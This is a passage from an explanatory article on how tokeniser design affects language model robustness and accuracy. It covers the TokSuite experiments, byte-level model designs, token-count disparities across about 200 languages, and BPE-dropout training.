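Repairing a finished model can't undo everything it learned from its old tokens. A more direct way to measure the error a tokeniser causes is to train several models that differ only in their tokenisers and test them on the same questions. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) did this in *TokSuite* with 14 published tokenisers, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. One of the 14, from the model ByT5, treats every byte as a token and has a vocabulary of only 259 entries.

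### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenisers

All 14 models have the architecture of Llama 3.2 1B, with separate input and output tables. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on about 100 billion tokens: 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. A token that appears in two vocabularies starts from the same random vector in both models.

The models still differ in how much text they saw and in their size. They were trained on equal numbers of tokens, but tokens in a large vocabulary tend to be longer, so 100 billion tokens are about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokeniser and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on unaltered questions but didn't explain why some models cope better than others with altered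 ones. Larger vocabularies also need larger embedding tables, which is the only reason the 14 models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, according to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026).

The main test has 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and then altered them in ways that occur in real use, such as adding typing errors, leaving out accents, typing Turkish as if on an English keyboard, or swapping letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. Two smaller sets cover arithmetic and science, and the three sets together have about 5,000 items. The table shows the share of its correct answers that each model lost when the text changed, so a fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent counts as a loss of 25 per cent. "Noise"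 covers typing errors, scanning errors, look-alike letters and misplaced spaces.

| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling | Average of all 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
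| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 59% | 26% |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 18% | 14% | 21% | 54% | 27% |
| Average of 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 53% | 24% |

The clearest effect of a single design choice is in the Unicode styling column, where the questions use characters such as circled or decorative letters. XGLM's tokeniser first converts these to plain letters, a step called normalisation, and XGLM lost 11 per cent of its correct answers, while the other 13 models lost between 51 and 61 per cent. But a model with this tokeniser can't write styled letters or tell them from plain ones. In the other ten categories, XGLM did slightly worse than average.

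TokenMonster was the most robust overall, although it has only 32,000 tokens and its developer built it from English text. It limits how many token sequences can stand for the same word, so "hello" doesn't get a second entry for when a space comes before it. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes it robust. That is plausible, but TokenMonster also differs from the other tokenisers in how it builds its vocabulary and splits text. The model trained with it was also less accurate on the unaltered questions. A weaker model has fewer correct answers to lose and more wrong ones that a change can turn right by luck, so the scoring may exaggerate TokenMonster's advantage.

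Vocabulary size and tokens per word didn't explain which models were robust. Versions of the Llama model with 300 million and 1 billion parameters both lost 26 per cent, while a version with 7 billion lost 22 per cent. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design is the dominant influence on robustness. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the losses for 13 of the 14 tokenisers lie between 22 and 27 per cent, and the largest Llama model differed from the smaller ones by 4 percentage points with the same tokeniser.

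TokenMonster, the best tokeniser, still lost 17 per cent, so using it instead of an average one would avoid about three tenths of the loss. The rest might come from information that the alterations destroy, or from weaknesses that all 14 tokenisers share, which comparing them can't reveal. Altıntaş and colleagues also tried token healing and exact byte-level probabilities, the two corrections for prompts that end inside a token, but they helped little. Most of the altered questions have faults in the middle of the text, where those corrections have no effect.

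### How much the tokeniser matters for ordinary text

Lopardo and colleagues evaluated 159 models on standard benchmarks with mostly unaltered text. The models came from three collections: the 14 TokSuite models, 45 English models that Schmidt and colleagues trained in 2024, and 100 new models, each trained on a single language (English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic or Vietnamese). Within a collection, models of the same size and language differ only in their tokeniser.

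The gap between the best and the worst average score was 4.5 percentage points in TokSuite, averaged over its five languages, and 5.0 points in the English collection. In the new models it was 1.7 to 3.8 points, depending on the language. Scores on single benchmarks varied much more, with the TokSuite models ranging from 36 to 82 per cent on one test of analogies. TokSuite has only one model for each tokeniser, so some of the spread may be ordinary variation between training runs.

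Developers would like to know which tokeniser is best before paying for a full training run. Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 measures calculated from the tokeniser alone, including tokens per word, the share of the vocabulary in use, and how well tokens match the meaningful parts of words. None reliably predicted accuracy. The number of tokens that begin with a space had the strongest correlation, at 0.27, and explained about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Once the researchers accounted for the model's total size, no measure explained more than another 1.5 per cent. Pairs of measures did little better than single ones.

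Comparisons of a small number of models can easily mislead. One of Lopardo and colleagues' own measures gives a token a high score if its characters usually occur together and many different characters can come before and after it, as with a real word. Among the TokSuite models, this measure had a correlation of −0.85 with average accuracy in English, so models whose tokens looked less like natural units tended to do better, the opposite of what Lopardo and colleagues had predicted. In the 100 new models, there was no consistent relationship in any language. With 29 measures and dozens of benchmarks, some strong correlations will appear by chance in any one collection of models.

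Letter tasks were also a poor guide to general ability. Lopardo and colleagues compared scores on seven groups of these tasks with the TokSuite models' average scores. Only one group correlated significantly, and it consisted of a single Farsi task with 40 items. A tokeniser can therefore make spelling harder without making a model noticeably worse at other things. The models were small, and many scored close to chance on some benchmarks, but leaving those benchmarks out gave similar results.

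### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A model can read bytes instead of word pieces. The simplest design, used in TokSuite's version of ByT5, has one position for every byte, so the model processes several times as many positions to read the same text. TokSuite trained all its models for the same number of steps, so ByT5 saw less than a quarter as much text as the Gemma 2 version. It still lost fewer correct answers to spelling and grammar errors in English than any other model.

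The byte-level model's advantage with noise was much smaller, with 14 per cent lost in English against an average of 15. One might expect a larger advantage, because a typing error changes only a few bytes but can break a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. Either this breakage does less harm than the example of a single misspelled word suggests, or the byte-level model has other weaknesses that offset the benefit, such as having been trained on less text.

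Newer designs reduce the computation needed by grouping bytes as they process text. The Byte Latent Transformer groups them into patches. A small model estimates the probability of each possible next byte and calculates the entropy, the measure of uncertainty that GlitchMiner also uses. A new patch begins when the entropy is high, meaning that the next byte is hard to predict.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the text so far ends in "strawberr". If the small model gives "y" a probability of 97 per cent and one other byte the remaining 3 per cent, the entropy is about 0.13, so "y" joins the current patch. If, after the next space, 20 bytes are equally likely to start the new word, the entropy is about 3.0, so a new patch begins. An encoder combines the bytes in each patch into a vector, the main transformer runs once per patch, and a decoder turns the result back into bytes. Predictable text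 needs few runs of the main transformer, which leaves more computation for text that is harder to predict.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, compared this design with token-based models at equal compute, using up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training text. They report that the design matched the token-based models, was more robust, and handled rare material better. When the compute used to run the model was held fixed, they found that its performance also improved faster with scale, because longer patches free computation for a larger main transformer. The objection that reading bytes is too slow applies much less to this design than to ByT5.

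*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes another design, H-Net, which also has an encoder, a main network and a decoder. H-Net learns where to place the boundaries while it learns to predict text, instead of using a fixed rule. Training can therefore move a boundary that leads to worse predictions, whereas a BPE tokeniser gets no feedback from the model's predictions.

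Both designs require training a new model. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a method that uses less compute by converting an existing token-based model into one that reads bytes. According to the paper, the converted models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, match or outperform leading token-based models of those sizes and run almost as fast. Conversion reveals less about how tokenisers affect a model than training from scratch does, because the original model learned most of what it knows from tokens. But the results suggest that a model's knowledge isn't closely tied to one vocabulary.

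### Which errors remain without a vocabulary

The five kinds of invalid input don't all disappear when a model reads bytes.

| Kind of fault | What happens in a byte-level model |
|---|---|
| Unreachable token | At most the 13 byte values that valid UTF-8 never uses |
| Under-trained token | Mostly gone, since nearly all bytes are common, but rare words are still unfamiliar |
| Partial-character token | Every character outside basic Latin arrives in parts, which the model sees constantly in training |
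| Non-canonical sequence | Gone, because a string has only one UTF-8 byte sequence |
| Common token that hides its spelling | Gone from the input, because every letter is there |

Byte-level models also avoid the trouble caused by prompts that stop in the middle of a word. The bytes of "Hello wor" are the first bytes of "Hello world", so "ld" has followed them many times in the training data. The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches, but this doesn't bring the problem back, because each patch boundary depends only on the bytes before it.

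A byte-level model would represent "SolidGoldMagikarp" with well-trained vectors for its letters, and could probably repeat the name. It would still have no information about the Reddit user with that name if the training text didn't mention him. It could also still produce incomplete characters, as models with byte-level tokenisers can.

A model that reads individual letters must still keep a running total to count them, which is consistent with Hou and colleagues' observation that models without a fixed tokeniser struggle with letter tasks. Carrying digits in a long sum also remains just as hard. Decorative letters are still a problem because a decorative "a" has entirely different bytes from a plain one. ByT5, which reads bytes, lost 53 per cent of its correct answers when the questions contained decorative letters. XGLM's normalisation helped far more than reading bytes did.

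### The same text in two hundred languages

One would expect a bad tokeniser to do the most damage in languages other than English. The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR), which LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026) describes as an interdisciplinary group working on underrepresented languages, compared tokenisers on sentences that professionals had translated into about 200 languages. For each tokeniser, it divided the highest token count for any language by the lowest. Infobae's *Usar IA en ciertos idiomas cuesta hasta 17 veces más* (2026) reports ratios from 2.7 to 17.

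| Tokeniser | Most tokens divided by fewest |
|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (Meta's translation model) | 2.7 |
| Gemini and Gemma | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss | 13.8 |

The ratio depends only on the languages that need the most and the fewest tokens. CLEAR also measures the share of languages that need less than twice as many tokens as the language that needs the fewest, and GPT-5 does best on this measure, with 78 per cent. Among the 20 languages most common on the web, the ratio is only 1.5 to 3.1 for nearly all models.

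A language's script has the most effect on how many tokens a sentence takes. With GPT-5's tokeniser, one of CLEAR's example sentences takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. Longer text can't explain such gaps, because even Shan, which uses the most characters of any language in the collection, needs only 42 per cent more than English. Burmese, Tibetan, Khmer and Lao are among the languages that need the most tokens. Infobae writes that each Amharic character becomes two one-byte tokens, but Amharic characters take three bytes in UTF-8, so at least one of the two tokens must be longer.

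These counts measure cost, because providers charge by the token. Someone writing in Amharic pays more for the same question and waits longer for the answer. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that doubling the tokens per word quadruples the cost of training, because attention compares every token with every other. That applies only to the attention operation, and only if the longer text has to fit into one sequence. Developers usually train on sequences of a fixed length, so doubling the tokens roughly doubles the cost.

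High token counts can lead to errors indirectly. A model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, so the earlier parts of a long conversation drop out sooner in a language that the tokeniser splits into many tokens. Pratyush Choudhury, an investor quoted by Infobae, gives the example of an AI tutor that runs out of room for a student's earlier mistakes.

### Why tokens per word and accuracy move together

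*The Token Tax* finds that accuracy is lower where words split into more tokens, across ten models and multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. One additional token per word was associated with a fall of up to 18 percentage points. If the extra tokens caused this, a better tokeniser would improve accuracy considerably.

Languages with many tokens per word usually also have little training text, because BPE creates few whole-word tokens for a language that is rare on the web. Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* (2025) names the lack of good data as the main reason for poor results in languages such as Vietnamese and Nahuatl. Amharic has both problems. It needs six times as many tokens as English in CLEAR's example, and Lopardo and colleagues couldn't train their larger Amharic model because FineWeb-2, a large public collection of web text, has less than 5 per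 cent of the Amharic they needed.

It would help to find languages that have little training data or a high token count, but not both. Asturian seems to be one, since it has few speakers and no data of its own in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but Infobae reports that it needs few tokens. Its resemblance to Italian and other Romance languages keeps the token count low, but should also help a model understand it, so good results in Asturian wouldn't show that the low token count was responsible.

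Comparing tokenisers within one language avoids some of this. Chiu's *TokLens* examined 24 tokenisers in 15 languages and found that no measure predicted scores on English benchmarks after accounting for model size, although some predicted scores across languages. We would expect this pattern if the amount of training text influenced both the splitting and the scores, because that amount differs far more between languages than between models' English data. Measures of splitting are also hard to compare across languages. Chiu found that GPT-2 uses 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, but this may partly reflect how one counts words in a language written without spaces.

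Lopardo and colleagues ran a stronger test with single-language models, because they controlled the training text. The same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others, so they adjusted the amount of text for each language in proportion. If a language needs twice as many bytes as English, its small model trained on two gigabytes for every gigabyte of English. They then varied the vocabulary from 8,192 to 114,688 tokens, which changes how finely the tokeniser splits the same text. Tokens per word did not reliably predict accuracy in these models either.

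This is the best available evidence that fine splitting in itself does limited harm, but it has gaps. Urdu had only about a quarter of the text needed to train the larger models, so they were trained on the same text three or four times. The analysis also compares models only with others in the same language, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between, say, English and Amharic would remain if both had the same data and equally good tokenisers.

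Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, built about 7,000 tokenisers for 97 languages, each from text in one language. Even with the same amount of training text, similar content and the same vocabulary size, the number of tokens needed for the same text varied widely between languages. A shortage of data is therefore not the only reason text in some languages splits into more tokens.

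The tokeniser can also affect how much content a model is trained on. TokSuite allowed each of its four other languages 15 billion tokens. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, its 15 billion tokens cover half as much, and the model learns less about the language. Lopardo and colleagues removed this effect by fixing the amount of content, but developers who plan their training in tokens don't, so in practice a poor tokeniser may lower accuracy by reducing the content in the training data.

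### Training on more than one split

Developers can keep the tokeniser but vary how it splits the training text, so that the model doesn't depend on a single split. Kudo proposed subword regularisation in 2018, and Provilkov and colleagues followed in 2020 with BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random. Suppose a BPE-dropout tokeniser with the toy vocabulary skips each available merge with a probability of 10 per cent at every step, and stops if it skips every merge available at that step. To encode "hug" as a single token, it has to join u and g, and then h and ug.

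| Split of "hug" | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| h·u·g | Skips the first merge | 10% |
| h·ug | Makes the first merge, skips the second | 9% |
| hug | Makes both merges | 81% |

BPE-dropout trains merge fragments that would otherwise get no training. After the toy algorithm has added "pug" and "hugs", the token "ug" never occurs in the corpus under the normal rules. With dropout, it appears in 9 per cent of the 20 places where its letters occur, or about 1.8 times in each pass through the corpus. In a real model, "rastructure" would also benefit, because "Infrastructure" is common. "SolidGoldMagikarp" would gain almost nothing, because splitting a text differently cannot add a name that the text lacks.

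Random splits should also help with prompts that end inside a token. A model trained this way sometimes receives " world" as " wor" and "ld", so it learns that "ld" can follow " wor". The improvement would be partial, because the tokeniser would still produce " world" as a single token most of the time.

Ghosh and Jyothi provide the best measurement of how training on varied splits affects large language models. Further training on varied English splits also made their models more robust to unusual splits in other languages, but users rarely produce such splits. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend testing BPE-dropout and subword regularisation as ways to combine the efficiency of tokens with the robustness of bytes, but none of their 14 models uses either. A fifteenth model trained with Llama 3.2's tokeniser and random splits would show whether the method also helps with real typing errors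 and missing accents.

The method splits the training text into more tokens, so a fixed number of tokens covers less of it. The model also learns to give some probability to several tokenisations of the same text. The fast methods that Hayase and Phan developed for unfinished prompts count only the canonical tokenisation, so they would be less accurate for such a model.
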